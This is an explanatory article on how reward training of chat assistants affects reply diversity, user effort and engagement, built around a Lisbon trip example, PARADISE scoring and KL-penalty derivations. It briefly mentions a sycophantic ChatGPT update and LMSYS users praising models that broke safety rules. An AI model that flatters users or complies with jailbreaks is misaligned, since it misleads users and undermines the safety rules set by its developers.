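# How training chat assistants to complete tasks affects user engagement and conversational diversity

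## What assistants are trained to do and what may change as a result

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer system that answers requests in ordinary language. Assistants that people speak to, such as Siri and Alexa, are usually called voice assistants. Modern chat assistants use a language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Developers train the model in several stages, and in the later ones they reward it for replies that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Replies that give users what they asked for tend to score highly.

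Users often want an assistant that simply completes the task. But training for this may have side effects. Replies may become more alike, questions and detours may disappear from conversations, and users may come to ask for less and leave more of the work to the assistant. Some of these concerns are based on experiments, and others on little more than plausible reasoning. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know roughly how developers make an assistant and exactly what would change.

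### How developers make an assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The result, a base model, only continues text. If someone types "Plan me three days in Lisbon in May", a base model might continue with a second traveller's post asking the same thing, because that is a likely continuation on a travel forum.

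The next stage is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. They collect requests paired with good replies and train the base model to produce similar ones. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of how it trains ChatGPT and of an update it had to withdraw, describes these replies as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the number of examples used at this stage grew from about 10,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, to about a million for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024. After this stage, the model answers the Lisbon message with an itinerary.

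The third stage is reward training, or reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and some procedure gives each reply a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies. In a hypothetical example, a policy might answer the Lisbon message with a full itinerary 70 per cent of the time, an itinerary and an offer to change it 20 per cent of the time, and a question, such as who is travelling, 10 per cent of the time. Reward training changes these percentages. It starts from a saved copy of the model, called the reference model, and a penalty keeps the policy close to that copy while training raises the reward.

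Some rewards come from human judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this method into collecting feedback, modelling the reward and optimising the policy. Typically, people read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and it scores far more replies than people could read.

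The other source is checkable success, which a program scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) summarises this as matching answers in mathematics and running the code in programming. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this has become the preferred method for training models to reason, and developers have since extended it to tasks without an answer key using rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader applies to a reply. A rubric for the Lisbon trip might require the plan to cover three days, respect opening hours and stay within budget. A reply that consists of a question would fail every item, unless the rubric also gave credit for asking.

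Standard training on human feedback scores one reply to one prompt. Lambert explains that the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the reply, so training does not take into account what a user would have written back. Developers can train on whole conversations instead, but this is not the standard method. Assistants now also go through many rounds of training. Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then merge them into one. This makes it hard for an outsider who notices a change in an assistant's habits to attribute it to any one reward.

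### Four quantities that come apart

A turn is one message from the user or the assistant, and a conversation is a sequence of turns. Complaints that assistants make conversations narrower usually conflate four things that can be measured in or around those turns.

*Reply diversity* is how much the assistant's replies differ across samples, users and prompts. A sample is one draw from the policy, so sending the Lisbon message in ten fresh conversations produces ten samples. If all ten send the traveller to the Alfama quarter on the first day, Belém on the second and Sintra on the third, reply diversity on this prompt is low. *Request diversity* is how much users' messages differ in what they ask for and how they ask it. *User effort* is the work the user does, including writing, specifying, thinking, checking and revising. *Engagement* is how much people use the assistant. It can be measured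 in several ways, such as turns per conversation, conversations per week, or return after some number of days, and these measures can give different results.

Request diversity and reply diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose that over a year travellers learn to ask for more particular things (a trip by wheelchair, a trip for birdwatchers, a trip on forty euros a day) while the assistant's replies narrow to variations on Alfama, Belém and Sintra. Request diversity has risen and reply diversity has fallen. The reverse happens if everyone copies the same one-line prompt from a magazine while the developers increase the randomness with which the assistant draws its replies.

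Effort and engagement can just as easily move in opposite directions. A traveller who gets a usable itinerary at the first attempt may return the next day for a packing list and the day after for an email to the hotel, typing one line each time. She does less work and has more conversations per week, but with fewer turns in each, so one measure of engagement rises while another falls. Another traveller notices that his itinerary includes a museum on a day it is closed. He leaves the chat, spends the evening checking opening hours himself and does not come back. His effort has gone up and his engagement down, but the log contains only two turns and no record of the work he did that evening.

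Conversation length is a poor guide to these changes. In eight turns about Lisbon, counting the assistant's replies, a traveller might discover that she would rather go to Porto, or she might make one request and then try three times to get the museum visit moved to Tuesday. "Conversational diversity" is a useful name for the combination of reply diversity, request diversity and the range of moves in a conversation (questions, alternatives, objections, changes of plan), but anyone who claims that it has fallen should specify which part fell.

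### The hypothesis as a chain

The worry about training for finished tasks is really four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. The reward favours replies that finish what the user asked for.
2. The policy that results gives fewer kinds of reply and asks less.
3. Users explore less and contribute less.
4. The narrowed logs feed the next round of training.

In the Lisbon example, an assistant rewarded for complete itineraries would stop asking whether the traveller has been there before. She would stop mentioning such things, accept the plan as it is and click the thumbs-up. Developers would then include her one-line request and her approval in the next model's training data.

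Testing the first link, that training rewards task completion, would require inspecting the reward itself or comparing its scores for a reply that finishes the task and one that asks a question. Companies publish little that would allow this. OpenAI says its reward signals try to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Its list does not include task completion. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", but it presents this as a product goal, not a training reward. The link holds more or less by definition for mathematics and code, where the reward is success at the task. For trip planning, it is an inference about what people who judge helpfulness tend to prefer. That inference seems reasonable,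 but it would be wrong for any developer whose judges or rubrics give credit for a well-placed question.

Testing the second link requires comparing the same model before and after reward training, on the same prompts and with many samples. Two training runs that differ only in the reward would be even better. Part of this comparison has been done. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined how often models ask clarifying questions, ask follow-up questions or acknowledge what the other person has said. It concluded that imitation training did not improve this behavior and that training on preferences made it worse. The models date from 2023, and the finding concerns whether models ask less, not whether they give fewer kinds of reply. Users of newer tools still complain of something similar. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study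 with 16 participants, one said that the coding assistant Cursor "just takes your command as law" and hardly asks for clarification. Such interviews can show that users notice the habit, but not that the reward caused it.

The third link is the hardest to test, and most of the worry depends on it. Testing it would take an experiment that randomly assigns live users to assistants trained on different rewards, follows them for months, including those who quit, and records what they ask for and how much of the work they do. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence comes from short tests on live users that track ratings or return visits, logs without random assignment, and laboratory sessions. A one-afternoon session can show that people write less when an assistant does more, but not whether the habit lasts into the next month or whether the reward contributed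 to it.

The fourth link requires evidence that logs are used in training and that narrower logs produce a narrower policy. OpenAI has confirmed a version of the first claim. Its April 2025 update of GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. However, ratings are only one part of a log, and a developer can add them to the reward signal without also adding the wording of users' requests.

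*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to work out how such a loop might behave. It models one assistant and a number of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements of the quantity and also hears the assistant's estimate, which is based on what the users believe. The users do not realise this, so they treat the assistant as an independent source and count their own opinions twice. The assistant then adopts these inflated opinions and passes them back to the users.

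Whether everyone's estimate converges on the truth depends on how much the assistant and users trust each other. Here, *N* is the number of participants including the assistant, *λ*₁ is the weight the assistant gives each user's belief, and *λ*₂ is the weight each user gives the assistant's. Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is at most 1, but the probability of this is zero if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, so a large group does not necessarily exceed the threshold. They leave open how much fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract this failure to converge.

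The model also describes beliefs, not requests, so a population could agree on a false estimate and still ask the assistant for very different things. The same researchers' analysis of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, is more relevant to the fourth link. They report sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after the release of new GPT versions. In some cases diversity also increased over time, which they suggest may come from users learning to exploit what the models can do. The loop would produce such a drop, but so might a release that brought in new users with different habits.

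### A rival explanation, and a possible benefit

Users may narrow their requests simply because the assistant fails at some of them. Suppose a traveller asks for a route by local bus, gets the number of a bus that does not exist, and from then on asks only for lists of sights. Her requests have become less varied, but training the assistant with a reward for completing tasks need not have contributed. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among users of a voice assistant, who adjusted the scope and wording of their requests or left. Interviews in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) also found that some people stopped using the assistant for a task after it failed at it.

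The two explanations make different predictions and call for opposite remedies. If finished answers narrow the range of requests, the narrowing should be strongest where the assistant does well, and an assistant that completes more tasks should make it worse. If failure is the cause, the narrowing should be concentrated in tasks the assistant does badly, and a more capable assistant should restore the variety. Both could be happening in different kinds of request. Logs that record requests but not the quality of the answers cannot distinguish the two explanations. An average over each month's active users cannot either, because it shifts when people leave even if nobody who stays has changed, which is known as a selection effect.

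Even if finished answers do lead people to write less, explore less and leave sooner, that isn't necessarily a problem. Many people use an assistant in order to do less, and OpenAI's description of its aims says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The same page makes an exception for personal decisions. It says that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should not give an answer but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. Trip planning falls somewhere in between. Two travellers may each send one line, get a complete itinerary in one reply and leave. The one who finds planning a chore only benefits, while the other would have enjoyed spending the evening with a map and might have ended up in Porto.

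## Choosing a measure of success

If two travellers each send one line, receive an itinerary and leave, their logs look identical even if only one of them was well served. Developers still need a number that measures success if they want to train an assistant to have good conversations. They could ask people to compare itineraries, check whether the traveller got one, look for signs of annoyance in her follow-up messages, or count how often she comes back, but anything the chosen measure leaves out will not count in training.

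### Success minus the cost of getting there

Researchers faced this choice long before chat assistants existed, with spoken systems that gave out train times. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues published *PARADISE*, a framework that scores a conversation by how well it succeeded minus the effort it required of the user.

To measure success, they give a test user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan. Each scenario has a key that lists the correct departure city, arrival city, time of day and departure time. Evaluators then compare the key with the details that the user and the system actually exchanged. Success is the statistic κ (kappa), which corrects for lucky matches:

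κ = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) / (1 − *P*(E))

*P*(A) is the share of details that match the key, and *P*(E) is the share that would match by chance. In an example with made-up data, a system gets 79.5 per cent of the details right and would get 7.9 per cent right by chance, so κ is 0.777. Correcting for chance makes comparisons between easy and hard tasks fairer, since a system choosing among four cities will guess right more often than one choosing among four hundred.

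Costs can include the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. The whole score is

performance = *α* × N(κ) − [*w*₁ × N(*c*₁) + *w*₂ × N(*c*₂) + …]

where each *c* is a cost, and N rescales every quantity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that they can be added. The weights *α* and *w* come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings. In other words, evaluators ask users how satisfied they were and find the weights that best predict the answers.

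Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented users and two systems. One system confirms every detail with a yes-or-no question, while the other includes the check in its next question. The first succeeds more often (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs 27 repair utterances per conversation against 10. The fitted weights are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, so the less successful system gets the higher score, although the difference in scores is not statistically significant. The number of utterances is left out of the formula because it correlates at 0.91 with repairs. Sixteen users are far too few to tell whether people dislike long conversations or dislike correcting mistakes. The distinction matters for chat assistants because some recent training rewards subtract a fixed amount per turn, which penalizes a useful question as much as a misunderstanding.

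Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success treats all correct solutions alike. It gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train over a slow one, or for useful information that the user did not ask for. The key is also set before the conversation starts, which makes sense for train times but means that a traveller who asks about Lisbon and happily settles on Porto would count as a failure. PARADISE is nevertheless still widely used as a baseline, according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods.

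### Judging the reply or the whole conversation

Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key, so developers ask annotators which of two replies is more helpful. An annotator usually did not write the request and never finds out whether the reply worked. If the request was for a three-day travel itinerary, she can see that the reply covers three days, but she may not check whether the museum it suggests for Monday is open that day. She also judges the reply against the request as first written, while the traveller may discover what they want only when they read the reply.

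*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) suggests how much a judgement of a reply can depend on seeing the user's later messages. The experiment used conversations in which a user had been dissatisfied with a reply, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection gathered on a website where people compare models. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new replies to each request, one of which took the user's complaint into account. A reward model scored that reply higher 48 per cent of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19 per cent of the time when its input contained just the original request, although the replies were the same. A reward model only approximates human judgement, but human annotators who see just the opening message also lack the information that the user revealed later.

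A developer can instead give the whole conversation to a language model and ask whether the assistant completed the task. This method takes later turns into account and is practical for millions of conversations. The verdict is still based only on the transcript, which does not include any checking the traveller does afterwards. The verdicts are also hard to check against human labels, because people agree only weakly on whether an assistant completed the task. The developer must also decide whether to ask about the task in the opening message or the one the user had in mind by the end.

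### Inferring satisfaction from what users do

Users often show in their next message what they thought of the last reply. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, most of it negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for missing information. Two labellers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (κ = 0.70). GPT-4o-mini did much worse, detecting only 36 per cent of the messages with feedback, and 39 per cent of those it flagged contained none.

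Praise was rare, and its meaning depended on who gave it. Requests that drew praise were better written than average in WildChat but worse than average in the LMSYS data, where many came from people trying to get a model to break its safety rules, who praised it when it complied. A developer who trained on the LMSYS praise would therefore reward many replies that broke those rules.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on feedback improves a model, with mixed results. One of their two models was Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They trained it on WildChat requests that had drawn complaints, paired with replies that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to address the complaints. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, rose from 6.09 to 6.86, compared with 6.19 after training on fresh GPT-4o-mini replies to random requests. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex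 requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the rewritten replies and rose to 28.7 with the fresh ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may then make it follow instructions less closely. If so, a complaint such as "I'm travelling with a toddler" could teach an assistant to assume that other users have toddlers with them, when asking would be better.

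Even a correctly labelled message can be ambiguous. "What about Sintra?" may mean that the itinerary missed something, or that the traveller is happy with it and moving on. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to average out this noise. For each of a user's past conversations, the method measures how the model's internal activity differs between its first reply and a reply after a follow-up. It then adds the average difference to the activity when the model answers that user's new requests. A language model acting as judge preferred the adjusted replies, including on new topics. However, the 40 users were simulated, and the method estimates how someone generally likes replies to change, not whether a particular conversation succeeded.

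Clicks and reading time provide evidence of users' satisfaction even when they write nothing. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this evidence for the summaries that a search engine writes above its results. Its data cover 6,589 searches in which users rated the summary from 1 to 5, and include what those users looked at, clicked on and searched for next. A click followed by long reading is usually a good sign in ordinary search, but below a summary it may mean that the summary left something out or made the reader curious.

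Their method has a language model interpret each action in context before it predicts the rating. The predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' actual ratings, so they account for about a fifth of the variation. Language models that saw only the query and the summary reached 0.37 at most. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers trained their own model on such ratings and only prompted the others. But including behaviour also helped in a smaller laboratory study with 31 participants and no such training, where the correlation was 0.41 with behaviour and 0.33 without it.

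Automatic scores for whether a summary was faithful to its sources correlated only weakly with satisfaction, at most 0.08 for the 6,589 searches and 0.14 in the laboratory study. The scores may measure faithfulness poorly, or readers may not notice errors. If readers don't notice errors, training an assistant on satisfaction does little to make it accurate.

### Why heavier use can mean worse answers

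Engagement is easy to count, but it can rise because a product got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked more relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug looked like a success on short-term measures of both.

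To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test randomly assigns live users to different versions of a system. The developers decide how many users each version gets, so the number of users can't measure success. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up, so Kohavi and colleagues want it to fall only if users still complete their tasks. They try to raise sessions per user, assuming that satisfied people come back more often.

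For a chat assistant, turns per conversation has the same problem as queries per session. Sessions per user is a better measure, but it can also mislead. A traveller may return the next morning to have a faulty itinerary fixed, while someone who has learned from the assistant how to plan trips may no longer need it.

Long conversations and frequent visits need not go together either. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, analysed the complete logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019 mainly to entertain people. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Brinkman and Grudin warn that this is only a correlation. Part of it may be a statistical artefact, because a single three-hour conversation gives a one-time user a very high average, whereas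 long and short sessions even out over fifty visits. The top 10% by average length will therefore include many people with few sessions, even if session length and number of sessions are unrelated. This does not explain why the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions.

The pattern also disappears when users are grouped by what they wanted from Zo:

| Main motive | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
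|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Romantic role-play | 10.2 | 40.4 |
| General conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Games and tools | 3.3 | 7.5 |

Brinkman and Grudin found that people who wanted a friend or a girlfriend came often and stayed long, while people who used Zo for games and tools did neither. Engagement was also above average among users who mostly cursed at Zo, some of whom continued even while it refused to reply. A developer who compared only average engagement could mistake a change in the mix of users' motives for an improvement in the assistant.

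OpenAI's stated aims for ChatGPT are close to Bing's. It tracks whether people get done what they came for and whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". It contrasts this with measuring time spent or clicks. Counting returns avoids rewarding a slow, confusing conversation for its length. But a daily visit could equally reflect usefulness, habit or dependence, and someone who plans one holiday a year may be satisfied and not return for months.

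### Four ways to plan three days in Lisbon

Suppose a developer randomly assigns travellers who ask for a three-day Lisbon itinerary to four versions of an assistant. The *straight answer* version sends a good itinerary at once. The *question first* version asks who is travelling and whether they have been before, then sends a good itinerary. The *faulty answer* version sends an itinerary that looks just as complete but includes a closed museum, and travellers then try to get the error fixed. The *open discussion* version describes several kinds of trip and discusses them with the traveller, and some travellers choose Porto instead.

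All the numbers in this table are invented. Ranks are in brackets, and more turns rank higher, as they would for a developer who wanted longer conversations.

| Version | First reply preferred | Task completed | Turns | Returned next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight answer | 70% (1) | 85% (2) | 3 (4) | 35% (3) |
| Question first | 25% (4) | 90% (1) | 5 (3) | 40% (2) |
| Faulty answer | 65% (2) | 70% (3) | 9 (2) | 20% (4) |
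| Open discussion | 40% (3) | 55% (4) | 12 (1) | 45% (1) |

The first column shows how often annotators preferred each version's first reply to those of the other versions. They rank the faulty answer just behind the straight one because they don't check opening hours. They rank the question last because it contains no plan, yet the version that asks it completes the most tasks. The open discussion and the faulty answer lead to the most turns, although travellers enjoy the discussion and struggle with the faulty answer. The return rate separates these two, but it takes too long to measure for a developer who has to decide within the week.

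Combining the measures requires deciding how much each turn should lower the score. Suppose the developer subtracts a fixed number of percentage points per turn from the completion rate, a simplified form of the PARADISE score. The question-first version has a completion rate 5 points higher than the straight answer but takes two more turns, so it scores higher only if the penalty is less than 2.5 points per turn. With a penalty of 3 points per turn, the developer would train the assistant to stop asking.

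The open discussion ranks last whatever the penalty per turn, but only because the completion rate counts travellers who chose Porto as failures. If these travellers make up 30 per cent of the total and the developer counts them as successes, the discussion's completion rate rises from 55 to 85 per cent, the same as the straight answer's. Any penalty per turn would still put the discussion behind the straight answer.

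## How training towards a reward makes replies more alike

Training towards a reward can turn a slight difference in score into a large difference in what users get. Suppose the Lisbon request has two plausible kinds of answer. Itinerary A covers the famous sights, and itinerary B keeps to neighbourhoods that few tourists visit. Before reward training, an assistant gives A 60 per cent of the time, and annotators who compare the two also prefer A 60 per cent of the time. If the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, the trained assistant will give A about 98.9 per cent of the time.

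### Deriving the trained policy

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard objective, which combines the reward and the penalty in one formula. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))

Here *y* is a possible reply, π(*y*) is the probability that the trained policy gives it, π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and *r*(*y*) is its reward. Both sums run over all possible replies. The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum, called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and is zero if the two are identical. The positive number *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

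To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from B to A. The average reward rises in proportion to *r*(A) − *r*(B), and the penalty changes too, because the policy now differs from the reference model by a different amount. As long as the gain exceeds the cost, moving more probability improves the total. At the optimum they are equal:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = *β* × [ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

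Dividing by *β* and undoing the logarithms gives the odds of A against B:

π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / *β*)

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, to the power *x*. The same balance must hold between any two replies, so for all of them

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each reply's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over all replies.

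The rewards come from the annotators' comparisons. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))). The odds of preferring A are therefore exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). Annotators preferred A by 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

With *β* = 0.1, the exponential term is exp(0.405 / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. Multiplying this by the reference model's odds of 1.5 gives odds of 86.5 to 1, so A gets 98.9 per cent of the probability. The table shows how the result depends on *β*.

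| Policy | Odds of A against B | Share of A | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.5 | 60% | 48% |
| Trained, *β* = 1 | 2.25 | 69.2% | 42.6% |
| Trained, *β* = 0.5 | 3.4 | 77.1% | 35.3% |
| Trained, *β* = 0.1 | 86.5 | 98.9% | 2.3% |

The objective doesn't require the policy to give each itinerary as often as people prefer it. A has the higher reward, so giving B lowers the policy's average reward, and only the penalty keeps the policy from always giving A. The formula raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/*β*, so they stay at 1.5 when *β* = 1 but rise to 57.7 when *β* = 0.1.

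Even at *β* = 1, A's share rises above 60 per cent, because the formula multiplies the annotators' odds by those of the reference model, which already favoured A. Xiao and colleagues point out that the policy matches the annotators' preferences if *β* is 1 and the reference model gives all replies equally often, but real language models never do.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards a minority's preference. In their simplest example, which has no penalty, 51 per cent of annotators prefer one reply and 49 per cent the other, and the best policy gives the majority's reply every time. A penalty helps when the vote is this close. With *β* = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both replies equally often, the formula predicts the majority's reply 60 per cent of the time.

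But a strong penalty can preserve an imbalance already in the reference model. If the reference model gives A 99 per cent of the time and annotators prefer B by 60 to 40, training with *β* = 1 reduces A's share only to 98.5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues drew two random replies to each prompt from small reference models and found that one was often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and shrinks as the text grows. The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because it concerns the probabilities of exact texts, and an assistant can word the same kind of itinerary in countless ways.

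Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising average reward and describes the penalty as merely opposing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every reply the reference model might give keeps some probability. All of this is consistent with the formula, in which a weak penalty lets the reward dominate and a strong one preserves the reference model's habits. The proof is correct, but by its standard B's share of 1.1 per cent would count as avoiding collapse, even though a traveller would need about 87 fresh conversations, on average, to see itinerary B once.

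### What happens when the pressure rises

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. The value of *β* also means little on its own, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing *β* by ten. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested what happens in practice as the penalty weakens.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposing values. The researchers trained models to favour one side of a value, such as predictability over flexibility, and tested them on questions left out of training. They repeated this for both sides of six values, so on average the untrained model chose the side being trained for half the time.

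In the experiments with reward training, they used Llama-3.1 and reward models trained on unanimous preferences. Converted to the *β* used here, the results were:

| *β* | Questions on which the model chose the trained side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 92% |

The trend fits the formula, apart from a dip to 86 per cent at *β* = 0.002. But a *β* of 0.1 had far less effect than in the Lisbon example, even though the preferences were unanimous. One possible reason is that the reward gaps were small, since each reward model learned from only about 220 to 250 comparisons. The measurements at weak pressure are also not very reliable. At *β* = 0.1, the model put only 13 per cent of its probability on the two letters that stood for the answers, so the percentage compares two small probabilities.

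Dierking and colleagues call this shift *default collapse*, meaning that the model rarely expresses the other side unless asked. Because a default can be harmless if it is easy to override, they also tested whether the model would take the untrained side when told to. The clearest results come from training by imitation, in which Llama-3.1 learned to reproduce the favoured answers. Afterwards, it chose the trained side on every held-back question. The share of questions on which it could follow instructions to take either side fell from 88 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

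The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. When it was told to take the untrained side, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. A traveller who asked such a model for a flexible trip would probably still get one, perhaps with more fixed appointments than she wanted. Real assistants also learn from many kinds of examples, while these models were trained on only one side of one value. The experiment shows what sustained one-sided training can do, but gives little idea of how much of it a commercial assistant undergoes.

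### Familiar wording as a tie-breaker

Annotators can make a model's replies more alike even when they have no preference between two ideas. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to choose the more familiar of two texts, partly because familiar text is easier to read. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged.

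To test for this bias, they used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured how familiar each reply's text was by the probability that each of two base models assigned to it. The more probable replies got higher helpfulness ratings.

Zhang and colleagues express this by splitting the reward into two parts:

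*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + *α* ln π_ref(*y*)

The first part is how good the reply really is, and *α* is the weight that annotators give to familiarity. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. (Their equation also has a noise term, which does not affect the argument.) Putting this reward into the formula for the trained policy gives

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) · exp(*r*_true(*y*) / *β*)

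So if two itineraries, A and B, are equally good, training raises the reference model's odds between them to the power 1 + *α*/*β*. With *α* = 0.57 and *β* = 0.1, this power is 6.7. If the reference model's odds were 1.5 in favour of A, training would raise them to about 15. A's share would rise from 60 to 94 per cent, even though nobody thought A was the better trip. These numbers are only an illustration, because the estimate of *α* is based on the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

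The study also does not rule out that annotators were rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. One of two equally correct replies can be clearer, and clear writing is often conventional, so a preference for clarity would look like a preference for familiarity. The effect on training would be the same, but removing it would also remove some of the clarity that users value.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that these judges also favour text they find easy to predict. It also finds that post-training, the stages after pretraining, made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when judging. This suggests that the bias does not grow much each time developers train a judge from a newer model.

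### What imitation has already removed

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) compared 4,374 generated stories and found that those from GPT-3.5 Turbo were more generic and repetitive than those from earlier OpenAI models. It suggested that too much alignment training was responsible. Comparing released models cannot test this explanation, because OpenAI may have changed many other things between versions.

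Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could examine each stage of training because they used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage along with the data. The researchers tested 13 copies on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics and story writing, and generated 16 replies to each prompt. They measured how much the replies differed in meaning, using a separate network that places texts with similar meanings close together.

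Three training routes start from the same base model:

- *Think* first imitates about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. It then goes through preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.
- *Instruct* continues from the imitation stage of Think, with about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources, and then goes through the same two later stages.
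- *RL-Zero* applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO targets the optimum derived above, but it trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
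|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss therefore came before the models were trained towards any reward. Nearly all of Think's loss came while it was learning to imitate two models, which left little for preference training to remove. Instruct regained some diversity from its broader examples and then lost it again in preference training. Both ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the examples determine when the loss happens, but perhaps not how much diversity is lost overall. They did not vary the examples while holding everything else fixed, and all the models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

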